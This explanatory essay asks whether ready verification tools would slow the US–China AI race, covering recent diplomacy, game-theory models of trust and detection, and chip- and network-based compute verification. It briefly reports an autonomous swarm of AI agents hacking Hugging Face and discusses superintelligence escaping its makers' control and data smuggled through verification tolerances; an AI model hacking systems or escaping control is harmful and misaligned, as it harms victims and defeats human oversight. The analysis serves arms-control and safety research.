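# Would ready-to-use AI verification change how great powers race?

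## The AI race and the question of verification

The United States and China make the world's most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government regards the other as its main rival in the field. Their officials have discussed the dangers of AI on and off since 2024, but they have not agreed on any limit to how fast or how far either country develops it. One common explanation is that neither side could check whether the other was keeping to such a limit. Many researchers and some AI companies want to remove that obstacle by building tools to check in advance. If tested tools for checking an AI agreement were available tomorrow, would leaders in Washington and Beijing decide anything differently?

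### What the two countries are competing over

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these numbers in a training run, in which computers process a very large amount of text and other data and gradually adjust the parameters to improve the model's outputs. A frontier training run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The finished model is a set of files that anyone who has them can copy.

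Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Engineers measure a training run by counting arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25 operations. Compute interests people who design agreements because chips sit in buildings and draw electricity, while an idea for a better training method leaves no such physical trace. Many proposals therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a training run falls under a rule.

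Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. In distillation, for instance, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives it some of the stronger model's ability at much lower cost. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of this kind. The Chinese government called the accusation groundless.

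Great powers are competing in AI for economic, military and intelligence advantages. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), private investment in AI is about 23 times larger in the United States than in China, yet American officials worry that cheap Chinese models will be built into software around the world and bring Chinese cloud services with them. Armed forces hope to use AI to coordinate large swarms of drones and make decisions faster than an enemy can. AI can also help gather intelligence by sifting satellite images for signs of an attack or breaking into a rival's computer networks. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the Trump administration in the AI talks with China, has described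 the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use in cyberattacks.

Estimates of that lead vary by source. In May 2026 Bessent called the Chinese "substantially behind". According to figures from Stanford University's AI Index, which Fudan University cites, the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between their answers.

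### Arms race or adoption contest

An arms race, strictly defined, involves two states building up their weapons in response to each other. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, doubts that the term fits. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025, he pointed out that AI accounts for roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget. He sees an "adoption competition", in which militaries gain more of an advantage from working out how to use the technology than from getting it first or having the best version. Armies had to learn how to use tanks and aeroplanes in the same way.

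The budget figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because private companies pay for most frontier development and their spending isn't in the Pentagon's budget. The point about adoption is harder to dismiss. If Scharre is right, a limit on training runs would leave much of the military competition unaffected, since an army can spend years finding uses for models it already has. Fudan University's account of American fears describes a similar possibility in the civilian economy, where China might be first to use AI on a large scale without ever having the strongest model.

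Cyber operations fit the adoption picture least well. Scharre expects them to see the fastest use of AI because these systems already operate in software, and events since the interview support that. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents acting autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any army having to reorganise first. Scharre also warns of an arms race in speed, in which each military hands more decisions to machines because it fears that the other's machines will react faster.

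"Race" is a fair word if it means that each side hurries because of the other. States can hurry for two reasons. One is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both arm. The other is competitive acceleration, in which a state speeds up to gain or keep a lead, whether or not its rival would agree to slow down. The two look much the same from outside, but better verification would directly address only the fear behind the security dilemma.

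### Verification, monitoring, trust and enforcement

Verification means gathering evidence that shows whether a party is keeping an agreed rule. For example, the United States and China might agree that neither will start a training run above 10^27 operations without telling the other. American analysts who count the cooling units in satellite photographs of a Chinese data centre are monitoring, and they would do this even without a rule. Their work becomes verification when they use the findings to check whether China is complying, for example by comparing the centre's chips and electricity use with the training runs that China has declared. Enforcement is whatever the injured side does after finding a breach, from making a private protest to restarting large runs of its own. Even a verification system that works perfectly can leave a government with no good way to respond to a breach.

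Governments rely most on trust, the expectation that the other side will behave well, where they have the least evidence. People close to the US–China talks disagree about how much trust the talks need. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that substance "will come only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued that a system for reporting AI incidents could start without strategic trust and requires only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. The case for verification is closer to Sun's view, because verification is meant to let rivals make a deal even when they expect the worst of each other.

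### A question about a difference

A verification system is deployment-ready if engineers have built it, tested it against determined cheating, and can install it within months of a decision. No government has such a system for AI today, so the question of what leaders would do with one is counterfactual. Answering it means comparing two worlds that have the same leaders with the same ambitions and differ only in whether the system is ready.

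Whether verification tools would change the race is a separate question from whether an agreement is likely. Let *p* be the chance that the two governments accept some mutual restraint without the tools, and *q* the chance that they accept it with them. The effect of the tools is *q* − *p*. To use invented numbers, if *p* is 5 percent and *q* is 15 percent, an agreement remains improbable, but the tools have tripled its chances and were probably worth building. If both are 60 percent, an agreement is likely but the tools have not made it more so. People can therefore favour building the tools even if they are pessimistic about diplomacy, or consider them irrelevant because they expect an agreement anyway. The effect could also be negative, if a clearer view of the rival gave one side a reason to speed up.

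Two things make *q* − *p* hard to estimate. First, nobody can observe a world in which the tools are ready, so the evidence has to come from theory, older arms treaties, and what leaders do and say now. Second, a ready tool provides no information about the rival until both governments let inspectors or instruments in. On the first day, the tools would change only which deals leaders could make, and leaders would still have to want one.

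### US–China AI diplomacy, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That November, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Fudan University, the planned second round of the dialogue never reached the agenda after Donald Trump returned to office in early 2025.

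Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. Bessent described its purpose as a protocol of best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The two governments can easily share that aim because it restrains terrorists and criminals without restraining either state. Bessent added that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead.

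China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version of the announcement. The American version, printed alongside the Chinese one in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differs slightly. It uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and promises the next exchange "by" November 2026, where the Chinese text has "in" November. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China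 and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

Neither government treated the arrangement as the start of joint regulation. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Asked whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

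Negotiators ran short of time in September and left the details for the November session, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television. They still had to define a "major risk" and decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what would happen if one side failed to report. On the American side, Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

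It is unclear whether that session happened. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so American officials may count it as the promised exchange. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but the account includes no AI session. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should take up next, still had a caption dating the coming round to November. Neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's public remarks after Shenzhen included agreed definitions or reporting rules.

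The Shenzhen talks produced a statement on military AI, but only the US side has described it as an agreement. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account includes only a general remark by Xi about human control. Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

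### Can anyone check these commitments?

None of them limits how much compute a country may use, how large a training run may be or how capable a model may become. Even if a verification system for training runs were ready now, it would have no rule to check. Bessent said explicitly that the military statement had "nothing to do with competition".

The promises about human control would be very hard to verify even with good tools. Evidence of compliance would have to come from inside nuclear command systems and military software, and the published commitments do not provide for outsiders to inspect either. Scharre told Rodriguez that a rival can count ships and aircraft but has no comparable way to measure an algorithm. The scope of the November statement is also uncertain. Bessent said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and then that "no major military operation"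 should begin without one. A drone that picks its own target in a minor skirmish would break the broader rule but might satisfy the narrower one. It is also unclear what involvement means when an officer has two seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

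The incident channel is easier to test in one respect, since either side can call and see whether anyone answers. In 1999, however, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Even a working line would not reveal an incident that one government chose to keep quiet, so silence from Beijing or Washington could mean either that nothing had gone wrong or that nobody had reported it. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism was an easily achievable way to build confidence, but that "in terms of actually dialling back competition, little will change".

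Fudan University instead proposes judging sincerity by the trade in advanced chips, where each government can see much of what the other does. In May 2026 US officials had reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but Nvidia had not yet delivered any. By November Bessent was citing a "paucity of orders" from China, and the Commerce Department had just tightened its rules again to cover chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Both sides can largely confirm these facts, but they concern export licences and purchases, which each government can change on its own at any time, and neither has promised the other anything about them.

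## The argument that rivals race because they cannot check on each other

People who want verification tools built in advance usually assume that rival leaders would rather both hold back, and that they race only because neither can be sure the other will. Political scientists worked out this argument during the Cold War, and more recent writers have applied it to AI.

### The stag hunt and the security dilemma

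The standard account comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. He started from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which a group of hunters can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. The hunters all prefer venison to rabbit, so each ranks the outcomes in the same order, from best to worst: trapping the stag together, catching a rabbit while the others wait, chasing rabbits along with everyone else, and waiting while someone else leaves.

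No hunter in this game wants to cheat a partner he trusts, but he may still leave his post if he suspects that another hunter has misunderstood the plan or can't resist a rabbit. Voicing that suspicion makes matters worse, because it gives the others a reason to leave first. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates. If they play only once, cheating is rational even for a player who is certain that the other will cooperate.

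States also face the security dilemma, which Jervis illustrated with the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also cut off Germany's colonies and trade, whatever the British intended. And governments can't bind their successors, so a rival that is content today may want more in ten years.

Jervis thought inspection can calm immediate worries and warn of trouble ahead when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to. But he thought even a perfect system could not guarantee that the other side would never turn aggressive. He also recommended splitting a large deal into a series of small ones, so that one betrayal does little harm and each side can watch how the other behaves before going further.

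Planners can also miss the cooperative option. Jervis quoted a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did, and favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would.

### When the dilemma is severe

According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables, one of which is whether attacking is easier than defending. If it is, a state can't wait for clear evidence that its rival is arming, because the war may be over before its own preparations are complete. A state has more time to correct a misjudgement when defence has the advantage.

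The other variable is whether offensive and defensive preparations look different. Forts can't occupy a neighbour's territory, so a country that relies on forts and a small army shows that it has no plans to invade. It would have to build other forces before it could. When the two kinds of preparation look different, peaceful states can recognise each other, get warning of an attack, and agree to ban offensive weapons. Jervis combined the two variables to describe four possible worlds.

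| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly secure |
| **Preparations look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and states must watch for warnings | Doubly stable |

He thought that most of history belonged in the top right of this table and that Europe before 1914 came close to the top left. But the generals of 1914 were wrong to think that attackers had the advantage, as trench warfare soon showed. Beliefs about a technology can therefore produce the dangerous world even when the technology does not.

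Leaders can also disagree about how much a lead matters. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a time, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. Only the opponents could have accepted slow or imperfect knowledge of Soviet work.

### Trust and reassurance

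The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed the hunters' suspicion into a theory of trust. In a 2005 book quoted by Wheeler (2008), Kydd defines trust as believing that the other side would rather cooperate together than take advantage of a partner who cooperates. Because this is a belief about what the rival wants, it can be expressed as a probability. The assurance problem is that two parties struggle to hold back when each would do so only if sure the other would too.

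Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argued that states can build trust through costly signals, which are actions that a trustworthy state will risk and an untrustworthy one will not. In his model, two players meet twice, and the size of the first stake can vary. If the first stake is trivial, a hostile player will cooperate in order to cheat later, when more is at stake. If it is very large, even a friendly player will be afraid to cooperate. At some range of stakes between these, only friendly players cooperate, so cooperating shows that a player is friendly. Kydd showed that this range exists however little the players trust each other at the start.

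In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates. The computer randomly made each player friendly or hostile and told both players how likely the other was to be friendly: one in three, one in two or two in three. In the second round, a friendly player earned $1 if both cooperated, 67 cents for cheating a cooperative partner, 33 cents if both cheated, and nothing for cooperating with a partner who cheated. First-round payments ranged from a fifth of these amounts to double.

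Medium-sized first stakes worked best, as Kydd's model predicted, but the players cooperated far less than expected. Under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, the model predicted that pairs of friendly players would always cooperate in the second round. In the experiment, the best rate for any size of first stake was just over 40 percent, and only 54 percent when trust was high. Friendly players who cheated in the first round guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, against 79 percent for those who cooperated, and many of the cheaters were too pessimistic. Students playing for a dollar may behave differently from presidents with large staffs, and the players had no inspectors. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people will cooperate as soon as the odds favour it.

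### The AI version

The most developed application to AI comes from Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*. They addressed people who want the United States to race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Those people assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put survival first. Katzke and Futerman accepted both assumptions for the sake of argument and concluded that such a race would defeat its own purpose, for three reasons:

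- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. If spies can steal the work instead, the leader loses its lead.
- A system strong enough to defeat a superpower would be disastrous if its makers lost control of it. The sudden jump in ability that would give a decisive advantage would also leave them the least time to develop ways of controlling it.
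- The few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and voters.

On this view, winning alone is worse than holding back together, so the race is a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma.

Their argument is limited to superintelligence projects. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its military and civilian uses are almost impossible to tell apart. In Jervis's terms, offensive and defensive AI preparations look alike, since the same cluster of chips can train a model that finds software flaws to repair them or to exploit them. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need the very largest data centres, though they concede that more efficient training could change this. An agreed compute threshold would similarly make a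 large undeclared training run a warning sign, even if the chips themselves were ordinary.

Jervis's other variable is harder to apply. A late warning is worthless if a lead of a few months would let one country disable the other's defences, but it may still leave time to respond if armies need years to make good use of new models, as Paul Scharre expects of most military AI.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, put more weight on the tools, writing that the success of any global agreement would depend on technologies that let each party confirm that its rivals follow the same rules. As an example of the problem, they cited US Vice President JD Vance's answer when an interviewer asked whether the United States would consider pausing frontier development if the risks became intolerable. Vance said he didn't know, partly because of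 the arms race. If America paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?"

The remark fits the theory well but is weak evidence for it. Vance was answering a hypothetical question, and a leader determined to win could give the same answer without committing to anything. His answer also raises two doubts, whether China would agree to pause and whether it would then keep its word, and verification tools address only the second. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse wrote only that assurance could become the main obstacle if the two governments came to take the risks of AI more seriously, which leaves open what the main obstacle is now.

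### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument that ready tools would slow the race has five premises:

1. Leaders in both countries prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.
2. Doubt about whether the rival would comply is what stops them.
3. Verification tools would remove enough of that doubt at a price both sides would accept.
4. Companies, agencies, legislators and other domestic actors would let leaders act on the result.
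5. The arrangement would survive changes in the technology.

Premise 1 is a weaker assumption than the stag hunt, in which players prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. Premise 1 also holds in a prisoner's dilemma, where players prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing but would most like to race alone, and some leaders may have those preferences. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers support premise 1, but only for leaders who share their assumptions about superintelligence. Vance's remark is relevant to premise 2.

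The argument depends on all five premises. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third. A premise can also be partly true, in which case the tools might slow only some parts of the race.

### A model of restraint with and without detection

A small model shows how detection could change a leader's choice. Two states each choose between restraint and racing, and each values the outcomes as follows. The numbers are invented, but the outcomes are in the same order as in the stag hunt, and the gaps between them are proportional to those between the payments Yoder and Haynes offered their friendly players.

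| Outcome for one state | Value |
|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 |
| It races alone | 2 |
| Both race | 1 |
| It restrains alone | 0 |

Let *t* be the probability that a leader gives to the rival's restraint. Without verification, the two choices have these expected values:

- Restrain: 3*t* + 0(1 − *t*) = 3*t*
- Race: 2*t* + 1(1 − *t*) = 1 + *t*

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 3*t* ≥ 1 + *t*, or *t* ≥ 0.5, where *t* is the probability a leader assigns to the rival holding back. A leader who puts that probability at 40 percent will race, despite preferring mutual restraint to every other outcome.

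Now add timely detection, which means discovering a violation early enough to respond before the violator has gained its advantage. Suppose that this happens with probability *d*, and that the injured state then starts racing too, so that both end up with 1. This changes the value of the two one-sided outcomes:

- Restraining alone: 1 × *d* + 0(1 − *d*) = *d*
- Racing alone: 1 × *d* + 2(1 − *d*) = 2 − *d*

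The expected values of the two choices become:

- Restrain: 3*t* + *d*(1 − *t*) = 3*t* + *d* − *dt*
- Race: (2 − *d*)*t* + 1(1 − *t*) = 1 + *t* − *dt*

The term −*dt* is on both sides and cancels. What remains is 3*t* + *d* ≥ 1 + *t*, or 2*t* ≥ 1 − *d*, so a leader restrains when

*t* ≥ (1 − *d*) / 2.

With no detection, the required trust is still 0.5. It falls to 0.25 if *d* is 0.5, and to 0.1 if *d* is 0.8. A leader who thinks the rival will probably cheat can then still do better by holding back.

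Most of this improvement comes from protecting the side that restrains itself. With *d* at 0.8, the required trust would be about 0.17 if detection reduced only the victim's loss, and about 0.36 if it reduced only the cheater's gain. Jervis likewise thought that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else.

How much the tools matter also depends on the value of mutual restraint, *R*. With the other three values unchanged, the required trust is (1 − *d*) / (*R* − 1). If Katzke and Futerman's payoff table is read in the order that fits their text, they set *R* at 10 to reflect the dangers of a race. Required trust is then only 0.11 without any detection, and it falls to 0.02 when *d* is 0.8. If *R* is 2.1, so that restraining together is barely better than racing alone, the same tools cut the required trust from 0.91 to 0.18. The tools therefore help most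 when leaders are only just persuaded that restraint is worth having. Leaders who saw the race as being as dangerous as Katzke and Futerman do would need little help, which fits the pair's view that political will is a bigger barrier than technology.

Unless detection is perfect, a leader who is certain that the rival will race should race too. Better detection lowers the trust a leader needs to choose restraint, but two governments that each expect the other to race can keep racing even when excellent verification tools are available. The model also has only one round. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study a repeated version of the security dilemma in which each side gradually learns about the other, and relations can spiral into conflict, get stuck there or move in cycles.

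### What happens after detection

The fall from 0.5 to 0.1 assumes that the injured state acts on every violation it detects in time. If it would act on only half of them, the effective *d* drops from 0.8 to 0.4, and the required trust rises to 0.3.

The model assumes that the victim of a violation responds by racing again, and Katzke and Futerman rely on this response too. The threat is believable because racing would be in the victim's own interest. But the model generously assumes that the victim catches up completely. If the violator instead keeps part of its head start, so that after detection it gets 1.5 and the victim 0.5, required trust is 0.3 again, even with *d* at 0.8. A state that had shut down its largest clusters or lost its best engineers during the agreement would be in the victim's position here, which gives both sides a reason to keep some capacity in reserve.

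The United States could also cut off a violator's supply of advanced chips. That threat works mainly against China, since American developers don't depend on Chinese chips, and it weakens whenever Washington tightens its export rules for other reasons. It is also slow, because the chips a violator already has would keep working.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals disable the project with covert cyberattacks on training runs or, at the extreme, physical strikes on data centres. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend warning rivals clearly how a conflict would escalate, building data centres far from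 cities, and making data centres more transparent. Verification tools might therefore be useful even to governments that never agree to limit AI, because a state that can see what its rival is building has less reason to attack on a guess.

A state that responds to a violation with sabotage doesn't have to catch up, but its mistakes do far more damage. If it responds by racing again, a false alarm turns an outcome worth 3 into one worth 1. Suppose instead that it responds with a strike that starts a war, worth −10. A 10 percent chance of a false alarm would then cut the expected value of mutual restraint from 3 to 1.7. Katzke and Futerman list attacks of this kind among the main dangers of a race. They doubt that an agreement would need such enforcement, because they think the prospect of conflict might be enough to make rational governments comply.

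Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would rather prevent violations than respond to them, since a penalty may come too late if the violation causes a catastrophe. They favour chips with a built-in secure processor that would block forbidden computations. If such a chip worked, a blocked violation would leave the other side with 3 instead of 1, and no government would have to decide whether to retaliate.

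### Two leaders with the same fear

A leader can fear losing control of AI and still race. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back if it could get the chance of China building one below 10 percent. If the Chinese government reasons the same way about America, both governments build a superintelligence despite fearing it.

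Verification faces a harder case when each leader also doubts that the other is afraid. Suppose both leaders have the values in the model, but each sees only a 30 percent chance that the other shares the fear, and expects an unafraid rival to race. Without verification tools, neither can put the chance of the rival's restraint above 30 percent. That is below the 50 percent needed for restraint, so both race, and each takes the other's racing as proof that the doubt was justified.

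With *d* at 0.8, restraint needs a trust of only 0.1. Neither leader has to change their mind about the other, so the argument passes the test in this respect. Each must still believe that a frightened rival would hold back at least one time in three, since 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. That belief is reasonable if both know how well the tools work, because a frightened rival would be making the same calculation. It is much less reasonable if either government privately doubts the tools or thinks the other does. If each leader saw only a 5 percent chance that the other was afraid, *d* would have to be at least 0.9.

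Kydd's theory offers one way to reduce the doubt itself. A government that plans to cheat has more to lose from inspection than one that plans to comply, so an offer to accept inspection is evidence of fear or at least of restraint. The better the tools are at catching cheats, the more such an offer reveals. A refusal is harder to interpret, because an honest government might also refuse in order to protect its military secrets.

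The size of the first step matters too. In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, when the first stake was a fifth of the second, fewer than 60 percent of cooperative first moves came from friendly players. When the first stake was twice the second, the figure was nearly 85 percent, but friendly players were much less willing to risk cooperating first. Either government could easily accept a trial inspection of one ageing data centre, so accepting it would do little to convince the other of its good intentions. Opening a large training cluster to inspection would be more persuasive, but a government would lose more if it had misjudged its rival.

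## What a deployment-ready verification system would have to do

A leader who could count on detecting 80 percent of violations in time would need very little trust in a rival. The detection rate that real equipment could achieve depends first on what inspectors must check under an agreement, because some claims about computers are much easier to confirm than others.

### Four claims to check

From easier to harder, a government might have to show that:

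1. a developer declared its large training run and described it correctly;
2. a given set of chips only ran existing models and trained none;
3. a model passed agreed tests before anyone put it to use;
4. nobody in the country is training a model above an agreed limit.

A declared run is the easiest to check because the developer cooperates and its figures have to be consistent with each other. Nvidia's H100 chip, often used as a unit of computing capacity, performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second in a number format common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, 20,000 H100s would take about 88 days to complete a run of 6 × 10^25 operations. If electricity records show that the building was busy for six months, inspectors can ask what it was used for during the other three months or so.

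Showing that chips were not used for training is harder. The same chips can usually do both training and inference (running a finished model to answer requests), so heavy use of a data centre is weak evidence of either. To verify a model's test results, the system would have to show that the model now in service is the one that passed. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the science of testing models is at an early stage. Even a genuine pass may therefore be weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous.

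A claim about a whole country also covers chips that inspectors don't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the search for undeclared work into accounting for everything that known data centres do and confirming that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Even a system that did the first task perfectly could miss a warehouse full of smuggled hardware.

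The most demanding proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a sixtieth of the run in the example above, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones, and require any cluster larger than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a monitored facility.

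At 40 percent of top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a single unregistered cluster of this size is not much of a threat. A hundred such clusters working together could do it in less than three weeks if coordination didn't slow them down.

The draft would also restrict research into better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that such research needs relatively few chips, so monitoring would have to reach well beyond the largest data centres. Defining restricted research by what a chip is doing is also harder than distinguishing training from inference.

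### Security features in chips

Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already produce evidence about their own work, using a feature called confidential computing. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries a valid signature, then loads a program and its data into protected memory that even the chip's owner cannot read. It computes a hash of what it has loaded, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit, and signs the hash with a secret key stored in the hardware. An inspector elsewhere can check the signature and compare the hash with that of an approved program.

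Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, described a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran code on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data. All three had inspected the code. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models. But companies designed confidential computing for business customers, and Harack would not bet on current versions surviving a determined attack by the United States or China. An attacker who extracted the secret key could sign false reports.

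A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts a separate secure processor next to the AI chip. In the version that Scher and Thiergart describe, this processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, and control which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with. An enclosure around the chip and the processor destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

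Evidence from the chip itself could show exactly which program ran, and Baker and colleagues expect it could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. But only chips with the necessary features can produce this evidence. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* that newly designed features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of AI compute. Inspectors also cannot confirm everything a finished advanced chip contains without destroying it.

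### Network taps and recomputation

Verifiers could leave the AI chips alone and record the data that pass in and out of the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for this purpose, and Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, drafted a complete system around the same idea. It would work like this:

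1. Technicians fit a tap to every data cable that enters or leaves the data centre.
2. A simple processor turns each block of traffic into a hash and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator gets a copy of everything on that line and can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
3. The operator stores the original data.
4. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the data behind them in a sealed computing facility. If someone has altered the data, the hash no longer matches.
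5. Computers in the facility run the task again with the same model, inputs and settings. They compare the result with the record, check that the rules allowed the task, and release only a short verdict.

An operator who claimed a cluster had spent the day answering customers would have to produce answers that the declared model really gives. The gateway makes it difficult to get the results of hidden training out of the building, but it doesn't prevent the training itself, and verifiers would need other evidence to account for the chips' remaining time.

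Even checking a model's outputs would not fully stop data from leaking out. Two runs of the same model can differ slightly because of rounding, so the check has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, an operator could smuggle 40 megabits a second out of a cluster of 200,000 chips, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes every run exactly repeatable would shrink the leak, and the researchers note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published such software in 2026.

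A cruder use of network equipment is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to the outside, which would carry text but not the constant updates that conventional training needs. But newer methods of distributed training exchange updates much less often. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, found that the draft agreement's limit of 25 gigabits a second would do little to hinder violators, except those using very small clusters. A useful limit would have to be much stricter.

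### What random checks can catch

Rerunning every task would take about as much computing as the original work, so verifiers would check a sample. Suppose that 1 percent of the recorded tasks are illicit and the verifier picks 300 at random. Each pick has a 99 percent chance of landing on a permitted task. The chance that all 300 do is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the chance of catching at least one illicit task is

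1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

The chance of detection depends heavily on the share of tasks that are illicit, but hardly at all on the size of the data centre, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. If 0.1 percent of tasks are illicit, the same 300 checks have only a 26 percent chance of finding at least one. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would raise that chance to 96 percent.

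The example assumes several things that a violator would try to undermine:

- The records are complete. No number of checks will find a task that nobody recorded.
- The operator has committed to the records before the verifier chooses, and can't predict the choice.
- Illicit work is as likely to come up as any other. If an operator packs a month of training into one enormous record, it becomes a tiny share of the tasks but a large share of the computing. Verifiers could avoid this by sampling in proportion to the compute each record used.
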